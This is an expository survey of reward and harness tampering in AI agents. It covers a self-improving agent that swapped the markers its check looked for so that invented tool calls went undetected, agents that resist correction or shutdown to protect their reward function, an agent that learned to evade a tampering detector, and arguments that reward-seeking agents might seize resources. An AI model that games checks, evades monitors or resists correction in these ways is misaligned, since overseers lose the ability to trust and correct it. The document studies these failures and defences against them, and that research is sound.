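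To measure this fault, the researchers had the harness attach special markers to its records of real tool calls. When the model imitated one of these records, it tended to copy the markers too, so the scoring code searched the model's text for them. An agent could get up to 2 points on each of three tasks, but it could get the second point only if the check found no made-up tool use.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average of 1.67, partly by removing made-up tool results from the model's text. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its ancestry. The last change replaced the markers the check looked for with a new record format, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

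The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. Hiding them did not prevent this case because the harness wrote the markers, and the agent was free to edit the harness. In the small program with Rule D, the equivalent would be tampering with the inputs to the scoring code.

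It is hard to tell whether the model made the change to raise its score. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, so it could have been ordinary tidying. Either way, the false score would have made the agent more likely to become a parent. According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught the problem through the archive's record of every change and found markers removed in more than one case.

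### An audit of harness changes

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the released records of several systems for changes of this sort. They classify each one along two axes. The first is the part of the harness's work in which the fault occurs:

- execution, which sets up and runs a variant
- evaluation, which turns its output into a score
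- selection, which decides what to keep
- recording, which stores results and versions
- propagation, which passes code, memory or records to later rounds

The second axis is the obligation that the change violates.

| Obligation | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it describes |
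| Procedural integrity | The code follows the procedure set for a calculation or decision |
| Authorization and access boundaries | An action stays within what the agent may do and reach |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and data keep their required contents |
| Provenance and source attribution | A result carries the right source, version and run |
| Required-set completeness | No required item, such as a test, is missing |

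For example, one edit changed an agent's calculated accuracy to 1.0 just before saving it, a recording fault that violates representational fidelity. H59's false signature would probably fall under recording and provenance.

An auditor can apply both axes by comparing the code before and after a change, without having to show that the change was deliberate or helped the agent. This makes the classification easier to apply, but it also means that many of the changes an auditor finds may have had no effect on any score.

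To choose an auditor, the researchers needed examples whose correct answers they knew. They took real changes from three systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation. The researchers then used the results to test eight language models and two classifiers they had trained.

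Sol found 86.7 percent of the inserted violations and wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of the harmless edits. GPT 5.6 Luna found 74.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The researchers used Luna to audit the real records and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best agent |
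|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ADAS searches for new agent designs, and AFlow searches for workflows that combine several model calls. ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its working files but does not evolve its harness. HyperAgents goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine because it can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes. In HyperAgents, 59 percent of the findings were in evaluation. Recording accounted for 30 percent of the findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine, while execution was the most common location for findings in ADAS and ScientistOne.

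These rates are hard to interpret because they could be too high or too low. Luna's false-alarm rate of 6.3 percent applies to single edits, and a round can contain many. If a round had ten harmless edits and Luna flagged each independently at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 48 percent. The real figure could be lower, because the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble violations. Luna also missed a quarter of the inserted violations, which could make the rates too low.

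The breakdown by type is even less reliable, because Luna identified the right part of the harness for only 40.2 percent of the inserted violations, counting those it missed as wrong. Luna and Sol are also from the same model family, so they may use the same criteria for tampering.

The large differences between systems are better evidence than the exact rates, because the same auditor examined every system. But even these differences could partly reflect how many edits each system made per round. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive and the choice of parents were fixed, so many of the findings about it must concern the agents' own logs and internal checks. This may be why Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in their agents.

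### Inherited changes

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestry of each system's best agent and counted the violations it still carried. In the two systems with long runs, HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the count grew over time. Some violations from the first ten rounds remained in the final agent 80 to 100 rounds later. They could not do this for ADAS because not enough information had been released to reconstruct its agents' ancestry.

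This supports the claim that such changes accumulate, but it does not show that the loop favors them. A child inherits all of its parent's code, so any edit remains until a later one removes it. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's average of 1.18 findings per round, three rounds of changes in a row would be enough to produce the 3.5 found in its best agent. The researchers would need to compare successful family lines with unsuccessful ones, or remove the suspect edits and test the agents again, to find out whether tampering helped agents win.

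Eurisko was designed to credit individual rules, but the Darwin Gödel Machine scores whole agents, so a bad edit can survive because the same agent also has a good one. If one edit improves the file editor and another falsifies an internal log, the agent's score may rise, and its descendants will inherit both edits.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, rates an agent by all its descendants. This can reveal the value of a change that helps only later. It would also let one descendant's false score raise its ancestors' ratings, much as credit for a worthless result would pass back along a chain of rules.

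### Replacing the test on a schedule

A fixed test stops being useful once most agents do equally well on it. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets its evaluators improve too. The system keeps each evaluator fixed for a period, then compares it with new ones on examples with known answers. It replaces the current evaluator only if the comparison gives fairly high confidence that a new one is more accurate.

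The system then erases every score the old evaluator gave. It has to test the agents again, so replacements become less frequent as the run continues. In a comparison run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents.

The researchers used this system to correct a bias in language models that review scientific papers. These models accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. The researchers rewarded each new reviewer for catching AI-written papers that the previous one had accepted. A reviewer that rejected everything would have failed on the examples with known answers. The search produced a reviewer that held both kinds of paper to a similar standard.

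The known answers play much the same role as Samuel's fixed weight on piece advantage. They stop the evaluator from drifting but limit what it can learn to measure, and they protect the system only if the agents cannot edit them. Iacob and colleagues describe their results as early and based on short runs.

### Comparison with Eurisko

| System | What the variants could change | Why the false credit paid | Who noticed, and how |
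|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Rules, scores, credit lists and control code | A name on good conjectures apparently raised a rule's Worth | Lenat watched a rule with a very high score as it ran |
| GenProg | Files on the machine, including the expected outputs | The test treated a missing file as a perfect match | Researchers inspected a sudden crowd of perfect variants |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The harness, including the code that wrote the markers | The check counted missing markers as success | Researchers read the recorded changes |
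| Systems in the 2026 audit | Different parts of the harness in each system | The audit did not measure whether it paid | A language model read the changes made in each round |

The Darwin Gödel Machine was better protected than Eurisko was before Lenat locked some of Eurisko's code. Its agents could not edit the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the function that searched for markers. But protecting that function was not enough, because it depended on evidence that the agent's own code supplied. If the researchers had recorded real tool calls outside the harness, a change to the agent's log would not have removed the evidence they needed.

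People became suspicious of Feldt's controllers and GenProg's broken programs, as they had of H59, because the scores were too good. Reading every change, as Luna did, can also catch tampering that produces a more modest score, but a person or a separate test then has to determine whether the change affected the score.

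## When a planning agent gains by altering its reward

Eurisko and GenProg made changes, many of them at random, and kept the ones that scored well. Neither program predicted that a false entry or a deleted file would raise a score. Before acting, a planning agent predicts the results of its possible actions and estimates how much reward each plan would bring. It then carries out the best plan it finds. If one of those plans alters the reward, the agent can choose it at the first opportunity, without first discovering by accident that the change increases its reward.

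In Eurisko, a heuristic gained from false credit because a formula turned signatures into Worth. Whether a planning agent gains by altering its reward depends on how it scores its own plans. Most of the theory deals with idealized agents that always find the best plan, and it doesn't settle whether trained systems plan this way.

### Counterfeit utility

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) lists these "drives": to improve themselves, be rational, preserve their utility function, prevent counterfeit utility, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Counterfeit utility is a high score on an agent's measure of its own success when the agent has not actually succeeded.

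A robot whose utility function counts the chess games it wins might keep the count in memory. It could overwrite the count with a million, but it predicts that this would leave it with a high number and no further wins, so it ranks that plan below playing another game. The robot also has a reason to protect the count from accidents and other people, because a false reading could lead it to play worse later.

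The same reasoning applies to the utility function itself. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of someone who tries to make a chess robot value checkers as well. The robot would resist because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept a change that keeps some of its original goals rather than be completely destroyed. In both cases, the system gives up part of its goal because it expects to lose more otherwise.

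Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalizes this argument. Hibbard proved that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change strictly increases its expected value.

These tendencies may be weaker than Omohundro supposed. Clark reports that the philosopher Gallow argues that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased toward such behavior but not guaranteed to show it. Gallow does still find a bias toward preserving desires.

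A bigger problem is that the claim about counterfeit utility depends on what the utility function refers to. The robot rejects a false count because its function refers to games. If the function referred to the number in memory instead, a million would be a real success, and overwriting the count would be the robot's best plan. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximize a reward signal, seem closer to a robot whose function refers to the number.

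### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. When the world produces an observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*), where *d* is a small program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first, *d* passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would rewrite *d*.

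A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as a number from 0 to 1 within each observation. It will program the box to replace that number with 1, and it can leave the rest of the observation alone, so it doesn't lose sight of the world. Before doing this, it has to be fairly confident that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and *r* the average reward the agent expects in a world with a box that it does not use. Using the box is worth more than *P* per step. Not using it is worth less than *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

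*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, this threshold is about 67 percent. At 0.9 it rises to about 91 percent, because an agent that already earns almost full reward has less to gain by altering its reward.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations match the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose that really reaching the goal takes eight steps, but the box can fake the matching observations in three steps with probability *P*. Faking them is worth *P*/8 and real success is worth 1/256, so the agent will use the box if *P* is above 1/32, or about 3 percent. Having a goal doesn't prevent this, because the goal is defined by observations.

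A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It will make the box produce something easy to predict, such as an endless sequence of zeros. Unlike the reward seeker, it has to stop observing the world to do this.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible, and it can't learn anything about the world behind the box from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They present all these results as statements with supporting arguments, which they consider less rigorous than theorems.

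They also mention that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box. It requires proof for rewrites of its code, but the box changes only the agent's inputs.

In a second version of the model, the environment can also change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the code either stays the same or becomes a "simpleton" program that always sets the box's output to zero. The original agent gets a reward of 1 for as long as its code survives, so its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The goal seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, which could involve hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

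Olds's rat pressed its lever a few more times after Olds cut the current, then went to sleep. A planning agent could predict that someone might cut the current and act to prevent it. The theory therefore treats a self-rewarding agent as a possible danger, even though an agent that only wanted a high number might seem harmless.

### The reward function, its inputs and its feedback

The delusion box covers only one way of tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a fuller classification based on what the agent influences. They distinguish the reward function that the designer intended from the implemented one, which is usually a program running on a nearby computer. An agent has three possible targets:

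- The implemented reward function. A bug in some versions of *Super Mario* lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
- The feedback that trains or updates the function. In a hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update.
- The inputs to the function. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

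They count interference with the feedback as reward function tampering, because the feedback determines what the function becomes. They treat the inputs less consistently, saying that reward tampering excludes gaming but later describing input tampering as a kind of gaming in which false inputs lead the implemented function to give the wrong reward. The robotic gripper that blocked a camera's view of an object is hard to classify for much the same reason.

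Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

*R* = *a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants diamonds, so *a* should be 1 and *b* should be −1. By mistake, the function starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent passes a tile where a user stands, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also switch either number between −1 and 1 by stepping on one of two other tiles, the one that controls that number.

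Suppose an agent can deliver one diamond and two rocks. It gets 1 point per step if it visits the user and delivers only the diamond, and 2 if it avoids the user and delivers only the rocks. If it also steps on the tile for *a*, both numbers in the reward function become 1, and delivering all three objects earns 3 points per step. An agent that plans for the highest observed reward will therefore avoid the user's correction, change the function and deliver everything, if it has enough time to make up for the extra steps.

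The agent treats stepping on a control tile like any other move. The step counts as tampering only because the designer regards the tile as part of the reward function and assumed the agent would leave it alone. The small program with Rule D raised a similar problem, since people could disagree about whether its credit list was part of the evaluator.

### Reading an incentive from a diagram

Larger systems have too many possible plans to check one by one, so Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which map the ways an action could affect a reward. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward and a circle for anything else that can vary. Solid arrows show what affects what. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

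To draw the grid example, start with a square on the left for the agent's first action, *A*. Put two circles to its right, one above the other. The upper circle, *S*, is the state of the grid, including where the diamonds are, and the lower one, *F*, is the implemented reward function. Put a diamond, *R*, on the far right. Then draw arrows from *A* to both circles and from both circles to *R*. This gives two paths:

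*A* → *S* → *R*

*A* → *F* → *R*

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the observed reward. The candidates for such goals are the circles on any path that follows the arrows from the square to the diamond. The path through *S* is the intended one, where the agent earns reward by moving diamonds. The path through *F* represents tampering. In a diagram with more steps, *F* would also have an arrow to the next step's reward function, so a single change could increase the reward repeatedly.

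The other two targets need extra circles. User feedback would need one, between *A* and *F*. The inputs would need two, because the path runs from *A* to the camera's condition, then to the image, then to *R*.

A path through *F* shows only that the agent might gain from tampering. If the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the path is still there, but the agent can't gain from using it. The absence of a path is much stronger evidence, because an agent can't increase its reward through something that has no effect on the reward. But this evidence is only as reliable as the diagram. A designer who doesn't know that a robot's motor heats its sensor will leave out that arrow, and may therefore miss an incentive.

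The dotted arrows matter for a different kind of incentive. Suppose a robot reads a thermometer to decide when to open a window, and its reward depends only on the room's real temperature. Every path from the thermometer to the reward then goes through the robot's later decisions, so the robot might gain by cleaning the thermometer to get better information, but not by faking a reading. If the reward also depended on the thermometer, a fake reading could raise the reward but would deprive the robot of information it needs. With a separate thermometer for its decisions, the robot would keep that information, so it would have a stronger incentive to tamper with the one used for the reward.

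### Three ways to value the future

An agent that could change its reward function might decline to, depending on which function it uses to judge the result. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess agent that enters its moves as text. A bug lets the agent enter a command that makes its utility function return the maximum value, 1, whatever happens.

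Let *u*ₜ be the agent's utility function at step *t*, and *h*ₜ everything that has happened up to the end of that step. The agent's action at step *t* can replace *u*ₜ with a new function, *u*ₜ₊₁. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The paper compares three value functions, each of which is the expected value of a sum:

| Value function | Sum | Who chooses the later actions in the agent's forecast |
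|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | *u*ₜ₊₁(*h*ₜ) + γ*u*ₜ₊₂(*h*ₜ₊₁) + γ²*u*ₜ₊₃(*h*ₜ₊₂) + … | Its current policy |
| Ignorant | *u*ₜ(*h*ₜ) + γ*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₁) + γ²*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₂) + … | Its current policy |
| Realistic | *u*ₜ(*h*ₜ) + γ*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₁) + γ²*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₂) + … | Whatever policy it has by then |

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents judge every step by their current utility function. The realistic agent also predicts that changing the function will change its behavior, while the ignorant agent assumes its behavior will stay the same.

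Suppose an agent has 10 steps and its task pays 10 points a step. It can spend the first step altering its reward, which earns nothing, and the reward will then read 100 for each of the other nine steps whatever the agent does. The agent will no longer have any reason to work, so assume that it stops. With no discounting, the three agents value their options like this:

| Agent | Leave the reward alone | Alter the reward |
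|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 10 = 100 | 9 × 100 = 900 |
| Ignorant | 10 × 10 = 100 | 9 × 10 = 90 |
| Realistic | 10 × 10 = 100 | 9 × 0 = 0 |

The hedonistic agent alters its reward, while the realistic and ignorant agents do not. The ignorant agent leaves its reward alone only because altering it would waste one step of work. It estimates that it would earn 90 after altering its reward, because it wrongly assumes that it would go back to work for the other nine steps.

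Even this small difference would disappear if altering the reward didn't take up a step. In the formal model, each action has two parts, something to do in the world and a choice of next utility function, so the agent can work and alter its reward in the same step. The ignorant agent then expects 100 points either way, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could make it choose the change. Measured by its original reward, it would then earn 10 points for the first step and nothing afterwards. The realistic agent predicts this total of 10, so it still prefers to leave its reward alone and earn 100.

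Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to adopt a utility function that returns 1 for everything. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do just as well by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. This is stronger than Hibbard's result, which showed only that there is an optimal policy without self-modification. Such a policy exists for ignorant agents too.

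The proof assumes that the agent knows how each action would modify it, which a real system would have to learn. It also covers only changes to the utility function. The chess agent could still alter the chessboard program so that it reported wins that never happened. In the 10-step case, the realistic agent scores tampering at 0 because its current function counts work done. If the function instead counted whatever number the agent received, the realistic agent would also expect 900 from altering the device that sends the number. This explains why Ring and Orseau's reward seeker uses the delusion box even though its utility function never changes.

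Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to an agent that judges the future by its current utility function, predicts how changes would affect its behavior, and has a utility function that refers to the world. If any of these conditions is missing, the agent may accept counterfeit utility or fail to guard against it.

A realistic agent also protects a mistaken utility function. Suppose the designer plans to switch the agent to a different task after five steps. The agent expects 50 points under its current function if the switch goes ahead, and 90 if it uses one step to prevent the switch. It will therefore prevent the switch if it can, even if the designer has noticed a serious error in the original task. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns could modify itself to stop learning.

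Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, note that none of the earlier work on agents that judge by their current values included a practical evaluation. Their algorithm was meant to provide one.

### Why reward data cannot expose false rewards

An agent could accept that some of its rewards are false and try to earn only the true ones, but it would have to work out which are false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, showed that it can't do so from the rewards alone.

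In their model, each state has a true reward, which the agent never sees, and an observed reward, which may be wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. This reading is obviously false to an outsider, but the robot could equally suppose that it is correct and that the reading for baking cakes is false.

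Suppose the robot reads a reward of 1 for each step in the shower and 0 for each step of baking. These readings fit a world where both are correct and a world where both are wrong, with the shower really worth 0 and baking worth 1. If the robot spends *k* of its 10 steps in the shower and the rest baking, it earns *k* points in the first world and 10 − *k* in the second. An even split guarantees 5 points, 5 fewer than the best plan would earn in either world, and any other split earns less than 5 in one of them.

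An agent's regret is the amount of true reward it misses compared with the best possible plan. If any true rewards and any errors are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. In the robot's case, the worst policy could miss all 10 points, and no policy is guaranteed to miss fewer than 5. The general proof pairs every possible world with one that has the opposite true rewards and the same readings.

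Allowing any kind of error is very pessimistic, so the researchers also considered easier conditions. They limited the number of states with false readings, made high true rewards common, and let the agent move freely and stay in any state. They compared an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that uses each reading as evidence about the true reward and maximizes its estimate of the true reward. In the worst cases that meet these conditions, both agents still have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 10 such states, they could miss an average of 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step.

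Surprisingly, trying to maximize the true reward doesn't help, because the agent still has to choose a state based on the readings. If the state that looks best is corrupt, the agent can't correct the mistake from the data, since only that state provides information about its own reward.

The agent can escape this problem if it can also learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, and at most one is corrupt, meaning that it gives false information. An agent that learns about each state only while it is there reads 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, both 0 or both 1. If each state gives information about both rewards, and the two reports agree, the agent knows they are correct, because both states would have to be corrupt to give matching false reports. More generally, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn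 a state's reward from one state known to be safe, or by a majority vote among the reports of more than 2*q* states.

Lenat had a similar problem with H59, because a Worth of 999 fitted both an excellent rule and a fraudulent one.

### From a covered camera to a struggle over resources

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne took this uncertainty much further in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box whose screen shows a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the screen and sends the number to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has observed fits two explanations, that reward is the number on the screen or that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a card with a high number in front of the camera. Their argument rests on six premises, roughly as follows:

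1. A sufficiently advanced agent can come up with explanations of its environment at least as well as a person can, so it will think of the camera explanation.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when an experiment is worth its cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the screen explanation.
4. The experiment costs little under either explanation.
5. If there is no theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it.
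6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four premises lead the agent to run the test. The camera determines the reward, so the card works, and the agent learns to control what the camera sees. The last two premises suggest that it can take control and defend it against people trying to stop it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that the result would probably be catastrophic, because the agent could always use more resources to make its reward a little more secure. They acknowledge that almost all of their premises are open to dispute or might be avoidable.

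A designer might dispute the third premise, hoping that the agent will simply favor the sensible explanation. The 10-step case shows how strong that bias would have to be. Suppose the agent gives the camera explanation a probability *p*. If that explanation is right, spending one step on the card raises the agent's total from 100 to 900. If it is wrong, the agent loses 10 points and goes back to work. The test is worthwhile when 800*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 1.2 percent. With 1,000 steps instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 1 in 9,000. An agent that plans far ahead would therefore need an extreme bias to avoid the test, which supports the premise.

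The fourth premise looks weaker if people are watching. Suppose someone who notices the card ends the run before the agent earns anything. Even an agent that is certain about the camera would then expect only 900(1 − *d*) points from using the card, where *d* is the chance of being caught. Honest work would earn it more if *d* were above 8/9, or about 89 percent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the agent's ability to avoid or defeat oversight. The last two premises imply that an extremely capable agent has that ability, but they barely apply to a system with a narrow range of actions.

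Whether tampering leads to catastrophe also depends on how much reward the agent must give up to gain more resources. In the 1,000-step version, successful tampering brings in 99,900 points. Raising the chance of keeping them from 99 to 99.9 percent adds about 900 points to the expected total, so the agent would give up as many as eight steps of tampered reward for it. A further rise to 99.99 percent adds only about 90 points, less than the tampered reward from a single step. The incentive to take more resources never quite reaches zero, but it can become smaller than the reward lost by taking them. The agent will keep taking resources only if its horizon is very long or it gives up very little reward to get them.

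A more basic dispute is whether training on a reward produces an agent that tries to maximize reward at all. The six premises describe an agent that already plans to maximize reward. Whether such an agent tampers also depends on how far ahead it plans. If it counted only the next step's reward, it would keep working, because working would earn 10 points on that step and putting up the card would earn nothing.

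## Agent designs that remove the gain from tampering

A designer can try to put the reward out of an agent's reach, as Lenat did with his protected code. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to protect the reward indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. They instead look for designs in which an agent able to tamper would gain nothing by doing so.

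### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Under current-reward-function optimization, a planning agent predicts states of the world instead of rewards, and scores them itself:

1. The agent uses a model of its environment to predict the states that would follow from each policy it could adopt.
2. It scores every predicted state with the reward function it has now, including states that come after a change to that function.
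3. It adds up the scores and takes the first action of the best policy.
4. At the next step it starts again, with whatever reward function it has by then.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, stepping on the control tile for diamonds would make later versions of the reward function reward both. But the agent scores its whole forecast with the current version, which rewards only rocks, so the detour uses up a move without adding to its score.

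In this design, the agent improves its model of the environment by comparing its predictions with what happened, and the user can update the reward function between steps, for instance by training it on human feedback. The agent doesn't choose plans based on the rewards it will later receive, so it gains nothing by tampering with the scoring code or the stored scores, unless the reward function itself refers to a stored number. This assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it would cooperate.

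The agent could still tamper with the inputs to its reward function. A robot could tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and a reward function that counts diamonds in the robot's predicted images would give those images the highest score. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the images. A model trained to predict later images does better if it keeps track of the real diamonds, because the pictures can come off the lens. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One version of a model might store 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would then reward the opposite of the intended behavior.

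### Guarding the wrong reward

One objection is that an agent protecting its current reward function also protects the mistakes in it. In the grid, whether the agent lets the user correct the initial mistake depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

A realistic agent foresees that a new reward function would change its behavior. It plans backward from the last step, working out its best action at each step for every reward function it might have by then. It predicts that after meeting the user it would deliver diamonds, which is a loss under its present function, so it walks around the user, leaves the control tiles alone and gathers rocks. It resists both tampering and correction because either would change its reward function and therefore its later behavior.

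An ignorant agent plans as if its current reward function would choose all its later actions, so it does not expect meeting the user to change what it does and has no reason to avoid the user. It takes the shortest route to the rocks, which passes the user. The user corrects the reward function, and the agent then gathers diamonds as intended.

The same difference appears when a designer plans to switch an agent to a new task after five of its ten steps. The realistic agent spends a step preventing the switch. The ignorant agent expects 100 points if it just works and 90 if it interferes, so it lets the switch happen. It also wouldn't spend a step helping with the switch. If the user had stood a little off the shortest route, the agent would have missed the correction.

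Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. The ignorant agent seems safer when people expect to revise the function, but it would accept malicious changes as readily as corrections.

To tell the two apart, an agent can treat what the user does as evidence about a fixed, intended reward that it never observes. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it has reason to trust the user's information, and it disregards a source it has reason to distrust. But the designer must specify in advance how corrections relate to intentions, because the agent can't learn this relationship from data without seeing the intended reward. With a bad specification, the agent could dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It might also interrogate the user forcefully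 to learn faster. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns from corrections but ignores possible future changes to its learning process, so that people can still replace the process if it goes wrong.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

These planning designs need a model of the environment and a reward function that the agent can apply to predictions. Many trained agents have neither, and just become more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high rewards. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for such agents.

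At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The algorithm applies the supervisor's approval score to the action the agent asked about. The score already accounts for long-term consequences, so the algorithm only tries to raise approval at the current step.

Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and pressing a certain button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next feedback. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

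| What the agent gets feedback on | Average score for working | Average score for pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| The action it carried out | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, the agent presses the button half the time when it asks about either action, so both scores rise by 5 on average. Working still scores 1 point higher, and the agent gradually learns to work.

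Uesato and colleagues proved that for policy gradients, a common training method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, the average update is the same as with no corruption. The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about, which they consider too strong for many real settings. If the button raised only the scores for button-pressing, pressing it would average 5 points against 1 for working. But if the agent pressed it less than a tenth of the time, pressing would average less than 1 point, and the agent would still learn to work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough, but they did not prove it.

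Drawing the actions separately is not quite enough for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. The agent's policy changes during training, and when the agent often presses the button, it also often asks about the button, so these questions tend to coincide with inflated feedback. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by making larger updates for actions that the agent asks about less often.

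### The REALab experiment

They tested the method in REALab, a platform of simulated 3D environments that stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks. An agent can change its own feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door. A large apple behind the door is worth 10 points, and collecting it ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true feedback and the value the agent read differed by more than 10 at any point.

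| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards it could not disturb | 6% | 14.8 |

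The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate was presumably accidental. The best decoupled agent had the same rate, but one-step approval accounted for most of the improvement. Among the Q-learning agents, it cut tampering from 78 to 26 percent, and decoupling then cut it to 12. The ordinary approval agents gathered apples until they happened on the blocks, threw one, and went back to the task. They did not look for blocks, because the chance to tamper later did not increase their immediate reward.

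The detector caught every episode in which an earlier agent tampered. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

The researchers averaged only two training runs per agent and used an unrealistically good supervisor. It was a network trained on the true rewards, and it could answer a question at every one of roughly 100 million steps, which no person could do. In a second task, the supervisor also penalized tampering. The ordinary approval agents then tampered in only 1 percent of episodes, so there was nothing for decoupling to improve.

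Decoupled approval protects a score after the supervisor has given it. It would even remove the gain from an action that put the supervisor in a generous mood, if the mood raised all scores equally. It doesn't protect the supervisor's judgment of a particular action, so an agent could still gain from actions that only look good.

### Screening each new experience

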